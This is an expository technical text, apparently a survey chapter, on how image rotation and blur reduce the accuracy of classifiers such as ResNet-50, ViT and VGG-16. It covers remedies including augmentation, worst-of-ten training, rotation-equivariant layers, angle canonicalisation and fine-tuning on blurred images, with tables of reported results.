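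| Angle | Blank frame (%) | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 76.1 | 78.3 | 76.6 |
| 5° | 4.0 | 75.5 | 77.8 | 75.9 |
| 10° | 7.3 | 74.5 | 77.1 | 74.4 |
| 25° | 14.1 | 69.4 | 73.2 | 69.1 |
| 45° | 17.2 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 59.9 |
| 90° | 0 | 49.7 | 53.4 | 46.5 |

Tilting the camera by 5 degrees lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points on average, while turning a photograph on its side lowers it by 26.4 points, about a third of the model's accuracy. Accuracy falls fastest between 25 and 45 degrees, by about 0.43 points per degree. Even at 90 degrees, the correct class is still among ResNet-50's five highest scores for 73 per cent of the images.

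When images are rotated by 90 degrees, ResNet-152 keeps 68 per cent of its clean accuracy, ResNet-50 keeps 65 per cent and the transformer ViT-B/16 keeps 61 per cent. The transformer is slightly more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but 3 percentage points less accurate at 90 degrees. This is weak evidence about transformers in general, because the two models were also trained differently.

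The largest loss occurs at the one angle in the table that leaves no blank corners and needs no interpolation, so orientation must be the main cause there. At 45 degrees all the causes act together, but Maheshwari's other tests help to separate them. Blanking out a rectangle that covered 16 per cent of the frame lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 5.9 points, while the 45-degree turn, which leaves a similar area blank, lowered it by 15.3 points. Corners seldom contain the main object, so the blank corners probably explain well under half of the loss at 45 degrees.

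Flips are another control because they also move every pixel exactly onto the grid. Flipping the images left to right lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.2 points. Flipping them up-down lowered it by 24.6 points, and lowered ViT-B/16's by 29.6. An up-down flip equals a 180-degree rotation followed by a left-right flip, and left-right flips barely change accuracy, so ResNet-50's 51.6 per cent on the images flipped up-down is also a good estimate of its accuracy after a 180-degree rotation. By that estimate, it classifies upside-down photographs slightly more accurately than sideways ones, possibly because a 180-degree rotation keeps vertical lines vertical and horizontal lines horizontal.

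### Why the network depends on upright images

People usually hold the camera level, so nearly all training photographs show the world the right way up. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) calls this photographer's bias and considers it part of the reason models fail on rotated images. The usual training recipe adds mirrored copies but no rotated ones, so the training set contains very few dogs with their legs pointing sideways.

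That fits the difference between the two flips. It also explains why the direction of rotation hardly matters, since rotating a photograph clockwise gives the mirror image of rotating its mirrored copy anticlockwise. ResNet-50's accuracy in the two directions never differs by more than about 0.4 points.

Rotation changes a network's features as well as its predictions. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) passed rotated versions of the same image through three models: ResNet-18; ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network; and DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. In all three, the versions landed on different points in feature space, so the features were not invariant to rotation. The similarities between these points also changed systematically with the starting angle. They offer this only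 as an existence proof, so it does not show how large the effect usually is, and features can change a lot without changing which class scores highest.

Rotation changes the features of some models more than others. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) compared the features of upright and rotated letters using cosine similarity. Similarity stayed high up to about 30 degrees and then fell in every model. It fell most in DINOv2 and less in SigLIP, which learned from images paired with text. The letters were black on a white background, so the ranking may differ for photographs.

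### The average angle and the worst angle

Average accuracy at one angle doesn't show how much a model's answer for a single image depends on the exact angle. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested this on a ResNet-50, allowing rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to 24 pixels in an image 299 pixels wide. They measured accuracy with a random rotation and shift within these limits. They also tried a grid of combinations on each image and counted the image as correct only if the model classified it correctly for every combination.

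The model classified 75.96 per cent of the unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 67.90 per cent when the images were rotated at random, and it classified only 44.98 per cent correctly at all 31 angles in the grid. So for about 31 per cent of the test images, the model was right on the upright version but wrong at some angle within 30 degrees. When the images were shifted as well as rotated, accuracy was 63.39 per cent for random combinations and 31.42 per cent in the worst case.

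Their random-rotation figure is lower than expected from Maheshwari's results. Interpolating between the angles in the table above gives an average of about 73 per cent for turns of up to 30 degrees. The studies used different weights and image sizes, so only differences within each study are safe to interpret.

Finding angles that fool the network takes no skill. Trying ten random combinations per image and keeping the worst one lowered accuracy to 47.83 per cent. Following the gradient of the network's loss, which normally finds the most damaging pixel changes, was much less effective and left accuracy at 63.12 per cent. Engstrom and colleagues traced this to the loss having many small peaks as the angle changes. A model may be right at 10 degrees, wrong at 14 and right again at 20. A moving camera records many slightly different tilts of the same object, so the worst case is a practical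 concern even when nobody is trying to fool the system.

They also tested whether the missing corners caused the drop in accuracy. They added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view after any allowed rotation or shift, and trained new models on the bordered images. Accuracy was 46.59 per cent on random rotations and shifts and 15.38 per cent in the worst case, compared with 73.60 per cent on unaltered images. Keeping the corners did not help, which is consistent with the evidence from the 90-degree turns.

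### Results for newer models

Singhal and colleagues tested three models on ImageNet in 2025, rotating each image by a random multiple of 45 degrees. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 73.3 to 49.0 per cent, a vision transformer's from 79.4 to 58.8, and CLIP's from 77.1 to 67.0. One image in eight stayed upright by chance, so accuracy on the rotated images fell further, by roughly 28, 24 and 12 percentage points respectively.

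CLIP lost less than half as much accuracy as ResNet-50, although rotation still lowered its accuracy by more than 10 points. The transformer did better than ResNet-50 in this test but worse in Maheshwari's. Which design does better therefore seems to depend on the particular weights, and neither study supports a general claim that transformers handle rotation better or worse than convolutional networks.

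Rotation also lowers scores in segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. *What DINO saw* (2026) rotated images by 90 degrees, computed DINOv2's features, rotated the features back and passed them to a simple classifier trained on upright images. The score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, fell from 0.762 to 0.456. An up-down flip lowered it to 0.476. DINOv2's pre-training without labels on a large collection of images has evidently not removed its dependence on upright images.

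Results are more mixed for large models that answer questions about images. Qiu and colleagues showed the models two pictures and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. On photographs, with rotations in multiples of 90 degrees, GPT-5.2, released in 2025, was right on 99.5 per cent of pairs and Gemini-2.5-Pro on 92.7 per cent. On sketches they scored 92.3 and 86.5 per cent. On handwritten characters turned by 10 to 90 degrees, GPT-5.2 scored only 75.6 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The smaller open model Qwen3-VL-8B answered "no" to nearly everything and scored 50.3 per cent even on photographs.

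Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models match the images by recognising the objects instead of comparing their shapes. If so, GPT-5.2's near-perfect score on photographs means it recognised most of the rotated objects. However, the paired images also shared colours and textures, so GPT-5.2 could have matched them without recognising the objects. The score can't be converted into an accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

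### Training on rotated images

The most direct remedy is to add rotated copies during training. Engstrom and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. In ordinary data augmentation, each training image gets one random rotation and shift. Worst-of-ten training draws ten random combinations of rotation and shift for each image, runs the network on all ten and trains on the one with the highest loss. The results below are for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 24 pixels in both training and testing.

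| Training | Clean | Random rotation | Worst rotation | Random rotation and shift | Worst rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.96 | 67.90 | 44.98 | 63.39 | 31.42 |
| Random copies | 65.96 | 69.28 | 47.25 | 68.60 | 32.90 |
| Worst of ten | 76.14 | 73.74 | 61.06 | 73.19 | 52.76 |

On ImageNet, ordinary augmentation raised accuracy on random rotations by only 1.4 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 10. It worked far better on CIFAR-10, where accuracy on random rotations rose from 75.36 to 91.14 per cent and accuracy on clean images fell by 2.6 points. As with other corruptions, results on small images don't reliably predict results on ImageNet.

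The augmented ImageNet model was also more accurate on randomly rotated images than on upright ones. This may be because nearly all its training images had black edges from the rotations and shifts, so unaltered photographs were unlike what it was trained on. When the same model classified several slightly rotated and shifted copies of each clean image and took the most common answer, its accuracy rose from 65.96 to 72.44 per cent, which supports this explanation. Much of the 10-point loss therefore seems to have come from the lack of these alterations in the clean images rather than from a lasting decline in the model's ability to recognise objects.

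Worst-of-ten training matched the standard model's accuracy on clean images and gained 5.8 points on random rotations and 16 points in the worst case. Training takes longer because each step needs ten passes through the network before the weights change. Engstrom and colleagues put the increase in training time at a factor of about six.

Classifying several transformed copies of an image and taking a vote can also improve a finished model without retraining. In one test, the copies were rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5 per cent of the image size. For the standard ResNet-50, voting raised worst-case accuracy from 31.42 to 40.21 per cent and lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points. Combining voting with worst-of-ten training gave 56.45 per cent worst-case accuracy and 74.92 per cent clean accuracy. Each extra copy adds one pass through the network per image.

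Rotating an image leaves empty corners, and a network trained on rotated images learns from whatever fills them as well as from the objects. On CIFAR-10, a model trained on rotations with black corners scored 91.09 per cent on random rotations and shifts with the same filling, but 87.67 per cent when reflections of the image filled the corners. Alternating between the two fillings during training nearly removed the gap. If a model is trained and tested with only one filling, the test will therefore overestimate how well it handles pictures from a tilted camera, which have real scenery in the corners.

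All these gains apply to the angles used in training. Training on rotations of up to 30 degrees, for example, does not cover sideways photographs. Citing earlier work, Singhal and colleagues add that the benefit of augmentation carries over poorly to classes with few training examples, and that too wide a range of angles can lower accuracy for some classes.

### Filters in four orientations

A network's layers can also be designed to be equivariant to rotation, so that their features change in a matching way when the image rotates. Cohen and Welling do this with group-equivariant convolution. A group is a set of transformations that includes every combination of its members and a transformation that undoes each one. Their simplest example beyond ordinary convolution is the group p4, which consists of all combinations of whole-pixel shifts and rotations by multiples of 90 degrees.

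An ordinary layer slides each filter across the image in one orientation, while a p4 layer slides four copies of it, each turned a further 90 degrees. For example, the filter (−1, +1) subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. Going clockwise, its four copies compute right minus left, lower minus upper, left minus right, and upper minus lower.

The earlier 3-by-3 image, whose rows are all 0 0 5, has a bright right-hand column. A clockwise quarter turn moves that column to the bottom. At the edge between the zeros and the fives, the four copies respond as follows.

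| Image | 0° copy | 90° copy | 180° copy | 270° copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright on the right | 5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Bright at the bottom | 0 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

The single filter of an ordinary layer no longer detected the edge when the image turned. With four rotated copies of the filter, the same responses reappear one column further along, and each map turns with the image. The 0° copy produced a vertical line of fives for the original image, and the 90° copy produces a horizontal line of fives for the turned one. The position of the response in the row shows which way the edge faces.

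For an image f and a filter ψ, Cohen and Welling write the layer as

[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_y Σ_k f_k(y) · ψ_k(g⁻¹y)

where y runs over the pixels and k over the colour channels, and g is one combination of a shift and a turn. Ordinary convolution is the case in which g can only be a shift. From the second layer on, the input consists of four maps per feature, so each filter has four parts as well. Turning such a filter means rotating each part and also moving every part one place along in the cycle. The layer can then respond to an arrangement, such as a horizontal edge above a vertical one, whichever of the four ways up the whole arrangement appears.

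ReLU and ResNet shortcuts preserve this property without modification, but batch normalisation must use the same scale and shift for all four maps of a feature. If the network ends by taking the largest of the four responses, its output is invariant to quarter turns. In the example above, the output is 5 for both images.

The four copies share their weights, so the layer has four maps per filter without four times the parameters. It takes about as much computation as an ordinary layer with the same total number of maps, so a designer who can't add computation has to use fewer distinct filters. In 2016 Cohen and Welling reported an error of 2.28 per cent on rotated handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10 they reported errors of 6.46 per cent without data augmentation and 4.19 per cent with it, and called both state of the art. CIFAR-10 objects are mostly upright, so the improvement there shows that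 small patterns such as edges recur in several orientations even when whole objects do not.

The p4 guarantee covers only quarter turns, so it applies when a phone is held on its side but not when a camera is tilted by 10 degrees. The method also can't be added to a pre-trained ResNet-50, whose filters don't come in rotated sets, so using it requires training a new network from scratch.

More recent designs extend the idea to vision transformers and to smaller rotation steps. In *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*, Ông and Bökman (2026) construct transformers that are equivariant to any finite set of rotations and flips that forms a group. One version divides the image into hexagonal patches, which fit onto themselves after turns of 60 degrees. They tested the models on aerial photographs with deliberately few training images. This setting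 favours the models because aerial photographs have no natural top and the built-in symmetry makes up for missing training examples.

### Estimating the angle and turning the image back

The third remedy, called canonicalisation, leaves the classifier unchanged. A separate step estimates the image's rotation, reverses it and passes the result to the pre-trained model.

A network that learns to output the rotation angle as a plain number gets large penalties for small mistakes near zero, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same direction but differ by 358 as numbers. *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (Woehrer, 2026) compares ways to avoid this problem on 16 networks pre-trained on ImageNet. One of the best methods divides the circle into 360 one-degree bins, with bin 359 next to bin 0, and trains the network to spread its probability over the bins around the true angle.

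With this method, a ConvNeXt V2 network had a mean error of 3.76 degrees on photographs from the COCO dataset, compared with 6.09 for the best earlier model. One of the trained models had 97.3 per cent of its estimates within 10 degrees of the truth. Most of the large errors were close to 90 or 180 degrees, typically in close-ups and symmetric scenes with few clues about which way is down. By Maheshwari's figures, a remaining tilt of up to 10 degrees lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by at most about 1.7 points, so an estimator this good could recover most of the accuracy lost on rotated photographs. Rotation may be harder to estimate on ImageNet than on COCO, because many ImageNet pictures are close-ups of one object.

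Woehrer also found that several models had learned to use traces of JPEG compression as a shortcut for estimating the angle. JPEG compression works in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and leaves a faint grid in the image. If someone rotates a saved photograph to make a training example, the grid turns with it, so a model can infer the angle from the grid. Saving the rotated test images again as JPEGs raised one model's mean error from 2.84 to 24.45 degrees. When Woehrer added a grid to photographs 20 degrees away from the true angle, two such models predicted the grid's angle in 97 per cent of cases. Saving every training image again after rotation suppressed the shortcut, and the 3.76-degree result comes from models trained that way.

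The blank corners left by rotating an image can also reveal the angle. In a smaller experiment, leaving them black reduced one model's mean error from 1.24 to 0.86 degrees. *Robust Canonicalization through Bootstrapped Data Re-Alignment* (2025) avoids this by masking everything outside a circle, so that the visible area has the same outline at every angle.

General question-answering models are much weaker than a dedicated estimator at identifying how an image has been rotated. *RotBench* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-VL-7B to identify quarter turns. The model recognised upright pictures reliably and upside-down ones with about 80 per cent accuracy, but during training its accuracy on one sideways orientation repeatedly rose as its accuracy on the other fell.

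Singhal and colleagues need no trained estimator. Their method, FoCAL, turns the picture to eight angles, 45 degrees apart, and keeps the version that looks most like a typical photograph. For ImageNet, they judge this from the scores that CLIP gives the picture for each class:

E = mean score − 0.5 · highest score

The method selects the angle with the lowest E, which favours versions of the image where one class stands out from the rest. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for upright images and for images turned by a random multiple of 45 degrees. In the last row, the system is given the true angle.

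| Correction | ResNet-50 upright | ResNet-50 rotated | ViT upright | ViT rotated | CLIP upright | CLIP rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 49.0 | 79.4 | 58.8 | 77.1 | 67.0 |
| FoCAL | 64.4 | 62.4 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Known angle | 73.3 | 70.8 | 79.4 | 77.4 | 77.1 | 75.3 |

FoCAL recovers 13.4 points of accuracy for ResNet-50 on rotated images, but it lowers accuracy on upright images by 8.9 points because it turns some of them the wrong way. Whether it helps overall depends on how many images are rotated. If a share p of them are in one of the eight orientations at random and the rest are upright, FoCAL improves ResNet-50's overall accuracy when 13.4p > 8.9(1 − p), or when p is above 40 per cent. For CLIP the threshold is about 22 per cent. FoCAL would therefore lower overall accuracy on an ordinary photo collection, which has only a few sideways pictures.

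*Rotation-Robust Regression with Convolutional Model Trees* (2026) found the same pattern on handwritten digits, where a similar search helped at extreme angles but did harm near upright. It suggests rotating an image only when the evidence for it is strong. Singhal and colleagues tried a simple check of this kind, comparing each image with its two quarter-turned versions, and could tell upright images from others with 95 per cent accuracy.

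Even perfect angle estimation can't restore all the lost accuracy. In the known-angle row, rotating ResNet-50's test images and then rotating them back lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on average. Quarter turns are fully reversible, so the whole loss must come from the four diagonal angles, at about 5 points each. Maheshwari's ResNet-50 lost 15.3 points at 45 degrees. If the two studies are comparable, roughly a third of that loss comes from missing corners and smoothing, and the rest from orientation.

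The search multiplies computation by about eight, or by about 56 in a version that also uses an image generator to score each picture. It covers the full circle in steps of 45 degrees, the same steps used in the test. A photograph tilted by 22 degrees could therefore be left uncorrected, which would lower ResNet-50's accuracy by about 6 points.

Singhal and colleagues compared the remedies directly on smaller datasets, and undoing the rotation usually did better than training on rotated images. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, accuracy on rotated images was 82.2 per cent with FoCAL and 74.1 with rotation augmentation. On STL-10, which has ten classes and larger images, the two were nearly equal on rotated images, and augmentation was 1.9 points better on upright ones. They also averaged CLIP's predictions over copies rotated around the full circle, most of which are still not upright. This method,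 which is close to the voting described above, gave 61.7 per cent on rotated CIFAR-100 images, compared with 50.6 for CLIP alone and 76.2 for CLIP with FoCAL.

### When orientation is itself evidence

A classifier that is completely invariant to rotation cannot tell a 6 from a 9. A corrector that turns every picture to its most typical position has the same limitation, because it may turn either digit into the other. The effect is milder for photographs, but Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth think object recognition, as these models are trained to do it, is quite likely not exactly rotation-invariant. Xiao and colleagues' experiment with quarter turns also suggests this, because the features became slightly less useful for identifying objects.

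This objection applies only partly to equivariant layers. In the example with four filter copies, the network lost the edge's direction only when it took the maximum of the responses. A network that takes the maximum later, or not at all, can still learn that a class nearly always appears in the same orientation.

Limiting the range of angles also helps. Rotating a 6 by 30 degrees doesn't turn it into a 9, and worst-of-ten training on such rotations left ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet unchanged. Equivariant designs can be limited in a similar way by using a smaller symmetry group. Ông and Bökman prove that a model with more built-in symmetry is a special case of one with less, so reducing the symmetry rules out none of the solutions the stricter model could have learned, though the less restricted model may need more training images to find them.

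A method can also learn the range of rotation angles from the training data. Singhal and colleagues describe two such methods. Augerino learns how far to rotate the training images, and InstaAug learns a separate range for each image. For digits, such a method could learn angles small enough that a 6 isn't turned into a 9. Singhal and colleagues object that a range learned in training can't adjust afterwards to new conditions. A model that learned its range from mostly upright photographs may still fail on images from a camera mounted sideways.

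## How blur lowers accuracy and what restores it

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights form a small grid called a kernel and add up to one. For an image I and a kernel K, the blurred image is

B(u, v) = Σᵢ Σⱼ K(i, j) · I(u − i, v − j)

which is the convolution of the image with the kernel. Areas of even colour stay as they were, because averaging equal pixels changes nothing. Edges and fine patterns become weaker.

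A Gaussian kernel has weights proportional to exp(−(i² + j²) / 2σ²), so the nearest pixels count most, and the standard deviation σ sets the width of the blur. An out-of-focus lens produces something closer to a disk, with equal weights inside a radius r and zero outside. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, explain that this disk is an image of the lens opening and grows as the object moves away from the plane in focus. They simulate steady motion with a line of equal weights one pixel wide, and camera shake with a random curved path of varying weights.

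Zoom blur appears when the camera moves quickly towards an object. The centre of the picture stays almost still while the edges smear outwards, so no single kernel describes it. Software can imitate it by averaging copies of the image at slightly different magnifications.

### How much detail a blur removes

An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. A Gaussian blur leaves each wave in place and multiplies its amplitude by

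H(f) = exp(−2π²σ²f²)

where f is the wave's frequency in cycles per pixel. Take σ = 2 pixels. A pattern that repeats every eight pixels has a frequency of 0.125, so the exponent is −1.23 and the pattern keeps 29 per cent of its amplitude. A pattern that repeats every four pixels has a frequency of 0.25 and keeps 0.7 per cent. The table gives the percentage of amplitude that remains for other widths.

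| Pattern repeats every | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 93 | 73 | 29 |
| 8 pixels | 73 | 29 | 0.7 |
| 4 pixels | 29 | 0.7 | under 0.001 |

The same numbers repeat along the diagonals because H depends only on the product σf. Doubling the width of the blur therefore has the same effect on H as halving the size of the pattern.

Motion blur reduces detail along the direction of motion but not perpendicular to it. If the camera moves eight pixels to the right during the exposure, each pixel averages one full cycle of any pattern that repeats every eight pixels from left to right, so the pattern vanishes. Horizontal stripes keep all their contrast because the camera moves parallel to them.

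The product σf also shows how much more harm the same σ does after an image has been downsized than before. Suppose a photograph is 1,024 pixels high, and someone blurs it with σ = 2 and then shrinks it to 256 pixels. The blur shrinks along with the picture, to σ = 0.5, and detail at 0.25 cycles per pixel in the small image keeps 73 per cent of its amplitude. With the same blur applied after shrinking, that detail keeps 0.7 per cent. To compare the two cases fairly, *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026) converts between them with

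σ_before = σ_after · S₀ / S

where S₀ is the original image size and S the size after shrinking.

Without that correction, the order of blurring and downsampling makes a large difference. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) tested three fine-tuned convolutional networks on 194 photographs of manual and powered wheelchairs. Blur applied at the network's input resolution lowered their scores much more than blur applied before downsampling.

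Enlarging a blurred image lowers accuracy further. Vasiljevic and colleagues resized ImageNet validation images to 384 pixels on the shorter side, blurred them with a disk of radius 8, and resized them again to 256 or 512 pixels for VGG-16, an older ImageNet network. On the blurred images, top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest scores) was 60.97 per cent at 256 pixels and 22.52 per cent at 512, while on sharp images it barely changed, from 90.88 to 90.76 per cent.

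Enlarging an image removes no information that a viewer could use, so the extra loss of accuracy at 512 pixels must come from the network. A 3-by-3 filter covers a smaller part of the object in the larger image, and a blurred edge is almost flat across so few pixels. Shrinking the image further raised accuracy under very heavy blur. With a Gaussian blur of σ = 8, accuracy was 17.39 per cent at 256 pixels and 30.15 per cent at 128, although the smaller size lowered accuracy on sharp images by almost 15 points.

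### What happens inside the network

Blur weakens the first layer's responses to edges. For example, the filter (−1, +1) turns the row of pixels 0 0 0 6 6 6 into 0 0 6 0 0, where the 6 marks the edge. If each pixel is first averaged with its two neighbours, the row becomes 0 0 2 4 6 6 and the filter gives 0 2 2 2 0, so the peak is a third as high. If the layer then subtracts a learned threshold of 3 before the ReLU, the response is 3 for the sharp edge and 0 for the blurred one.

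*Effects of Image Degradations to CNN-based Image Classification* (Pei, Huang and colleagues, 2018) examines the feature maps after each of the five pooling layers in a VGG-16 pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on Caltech-256, a set of 30,607 photographs in 257 classes. After the first two pooling layers, the object was less distinct in the maps of degraded images than in those of clear images. In the later layers, the strongest responses no longer marked out the object, and the network classified a motion-blurred butterfly as a mushroom. Pei and colleagues conclude that weak low-level features degrade the high-level features computed from them.

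*Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2016) complicates this account. It compared VGG-16's responses to a sharp and a blurred photograph of a Persian cat, and found that blur changed the first layer's responses only slightly but changed the last convolutional layer's a great deal. The disagreement with Pei and colleagues may only reflect the strength of the blur, since they used streaks of 15 pixels or more. Small early changes could also grow from layer to layer, which is how Dodge and Karam interpret their result. All this evidence comes from inspecting a few example images.

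Vasiljevic and colleagues recorded which features were positive and which were zero at every position in a feature map, then counted how many differed between a sharp and a blurred copy of the same image. In the original VGG-16, the copies differed at every depth. After fine-tuning on blurred images, they still differed strongly in the early layers but were similar at the fifth pooling layer and, to a lesser extent, at the fourth. Altered early responses therefore don't necessarily cause a wrong answer, because later layers can learn to produce much the same features from them if training includes blurred images.

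Blur moves the class scores closer together in a network without such training. Vasiljevic and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero when all the probability falls on one class and rises as it spreads. VGG-16's average entropy was 1.18 on sharp images, 2.61 on images blurred with a disk of radius 4, and 3.80 with a disk of radius 8. Dividing the probability equally among about 45 classes would also give an entropy of 3.80.

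Low confidence could serve as a warning, though not a dependable one. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest that a system might respond to it by asking the user for another picture. But *AQuA*, a study of video analysis by Paul, Drolia and colleagues (2021), shows a photograph with barely visible motion blur that a ResNet-101 misclassified with 41.6 per cent confidence, which is high for a choice among 1,000 classes.

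### Measured losses on ImageNet

In 2016, Dodge and Karam ran one of the first large tests, blurring 10,000 ImageNet validation images, ten from each class, with Gaussians of σ = 1 to 9 pixels. The filter window was only four σ wide, which cut off the tails and made the blur slightly weaker than a full Gaussian with the same σ. All four networks, including VGG-16 and a copy of AlexNet, lost a lot of accuracy even at moderate blur. At σ = 2, for example, VGG-16 classified a Persian cat as a toy poodle.

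In the same test, JPEG compression barely affected accuracy until the quality setting fell below 10 out of 100. Dodge and Karam suggest that the networks rely on particular textures, which blur removes. The deeper networks were more robust to noise than the shallow ones, but all of them were very sensitive to blur.

The table shows how VGG-16's top-5 accuracy depends on the blur kernel, using figures from Vasiljevic and colleagues. The input size is 256 pixels, and kernel sizes are measured on the 384-pixel images.

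| Blur | Top-5 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 90.88 |
| Disk, radius 2 | 88.06 |
| Disk, radius 4 | 81.48 |
| Disk, radius 6 | 72.69 |
| Disk, radius 8 | 60.97 |
| Horizontal motion, 8 pixels | 83.32 |
| Camera shake | 69.02 |
| Gaussian, σ = 4 | 62.38 |
| Gaussian, σ = 8 | 17.39 |

A ResNet did slightly better but followed the same course, from 92.89 per cent on sharp images to 66.14 with the largest disk.

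On ImageNet-C's four kinds of blur, ResNet-50's corruption errors (its errors as a percentage of AlexNet's) are 75 for defocus, 89 for frosted glass, 78 for motion and 80 for zoom. ResNet-50 therefore makes fewer errors than AlexNet on every kind of blur. On clean images, however, its error rate is only 55 per cent of AlexNet's, so blur removes much of its advantage. Multiplying the corruption errors by the AlexNet error rates that Hendrycks and Dietterich published gives ResNet-50's own error rates.

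| Images | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 error (%) | ResNet-50 as % of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.5 | 23.9 | 55 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 61.5 | 75 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 82.6 | 73.5 | 89 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 61.3 | 78 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 63.8 | 80 |

Blur adds 37 to 50 percentage points to ResNet-50's error rate and 35 to 39 points to AlexNet's. ResNet-50, the newer network, loses less accuracy than AlexNet only under defocus blur, and the difference there is slight. Frosted-glass blur raises ResNet-50's error rate the most, possibly because it shuffles nearby pixels and so adds false detail as well as removing real detail.

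Paul and colleagues plotted accuracy against the strength of each distortion for a ResNet-101 and found similar curves for four other classifiers. Accuracy fell almost linearly as motion or defocus blur increased. If the decline is linear, even mild blur lowers accuracy. By contrast, the classifier tolerated moderate changes in brightness but failed abruptly once the brightness factor passed 1.25.

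Vasiljevic and colleagues' results for VGG-16 are less discouraging about mild blur. Each two-pixel increase in disk radius lowered accuracy more than the last, by 2.8, 6.6, 8.8 and then 11.7 points. The two studies used different networks and ranges of blur, so "almost linear" is best read as describing one set of curves. In both studies, even slight blur lowered accuracy.

### Blurred photographs from blind photographers

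Synthetic blur covers the whole picture evenly and comes without other faults. *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* offers a more realistic test, with 8,900 phone pictures that blind people took to find out what was in front of them. Workers labelled the pictures with 200 ImageNet categories, and earlier annotations recorded quality problems, including blur in 2,528 pictures. In 2023, Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari, who collected the pictures, tested 100 ImageNet models on them, counting a prediction as correct if it matched any object in the picture. These are the five most accurate models.

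| Model | ImageNet | No quality flaw | Blurred | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOLO-D5 | 87.0 | 59.7 | 56.9 | 49.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.8 | 56.0 | 52.7 | 44.2 |
| ViT-L/16 | 87.1 | 56.2 | 52.0 | 46.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 84.2 | 54.8 | 50.0 | 41.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.0 | 54.9 | 49.2 | 42.4 |

Blur accounts for a drop in accuracy of 3 to 6 points in these models, and of about 6 points across all 100. Rotation is associated with a larger drop, 14.6 points on average. Both are smaller than the gap of 27 to 31 points between ImageNet and the unflawed pictures in the new set, so most of the loss is unrelated to image quality as the annotators judged it.

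The 6-point gap probably understates the effect of blur. The dataset includes a picture only if at least two of five people mentioned the object when describing it, which excludes pictures too blurred for people to recognize the object. The blurred and unflawed groups contain different photographs, and a blurred picture may also be badly framed, so the comparison is less controlled than testing the same photographs with and without blur.

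The models' results on ImageNet-C's synthetic blurs only roughly predicted their results on these pictures. Across 90 models, every 10 additional points on the synthetic blurs was associated with about 4 more on the real ones. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari suspect that methods designed around ImageNet-C fit its artificial corruptions too closely.

### Fine-tuning on blurred images

The simplest remedy is to continue training on a mixture of sharp and blurred images. Vasiljevic and colleagues trained VGG-16 this way for only three passes through the ImageNet training set. They blurred each image with a randomly chosen kernel or left it sharp. The table gives top-5 accuracy for several training mixtures, where "four disks" means radii of 2, 4, 6 and 8.

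| Test images | Original model | Sharp + radius 4 | Sharp + four disks | Radius 8 only | Sharp + camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.88 | 91.36 | 90.59 | 16.10 | 90.56 |
| Disk, radius 4 | 81.48 | 89.84 | 89.44 | 67.03 | 87.79 |
| Disk, radius 8 | 60.97 | 66.90 | 87.01 | 88.43 | 82.36 |
| Camera shake | 69.02 | 73.18 | 80.78 | 60.52 | 88.84 |
| Horizontal motion | 83.32 | 81.09 | 80.66 | 28.02 | 88.52 |

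Fine-tuning on images blurred with the four disks raised accuracy at radius 8 by 26 points, which is 87 per cent of what blur had taken away, and lowered accuracy on sharp images by 0.3 points. The blurred images must therefore have contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network failed mainly because it had never learned to use that information.

The network trained only on images with a blur of radius 8 did best on that blur, by about one and a half percentage points, but recognised only 16 per cent of sharp images. Training on a mix of sharp and moderately blurred images raised accuracy on sharp images by half a point. Vasiljevic and colleagues think the blur acted as data augmentation, but the extra training alone might have had the same effect, and they don't report a model fine-tuned for as long on sharp images only.

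Training on one kernel helps with some others. Training on disks raised accuracy under camera shake by 12 points, and training on camera shake raised accuracy under disk blur of radius 8 by 21. But training on disks lowered accuracy under straight horizontal motion by almost 3 points, while training on camera shake raised it by 5. A disk removes fine detail equally in all directions, whereas a straight streak removes it in only one, so a network trained only on disks has had no examples of streaks. The random paths of camera shake contain streaks in many directions. If the type of blur is unknown in advance, camera shake looks like the best single kernel in this table to train on.

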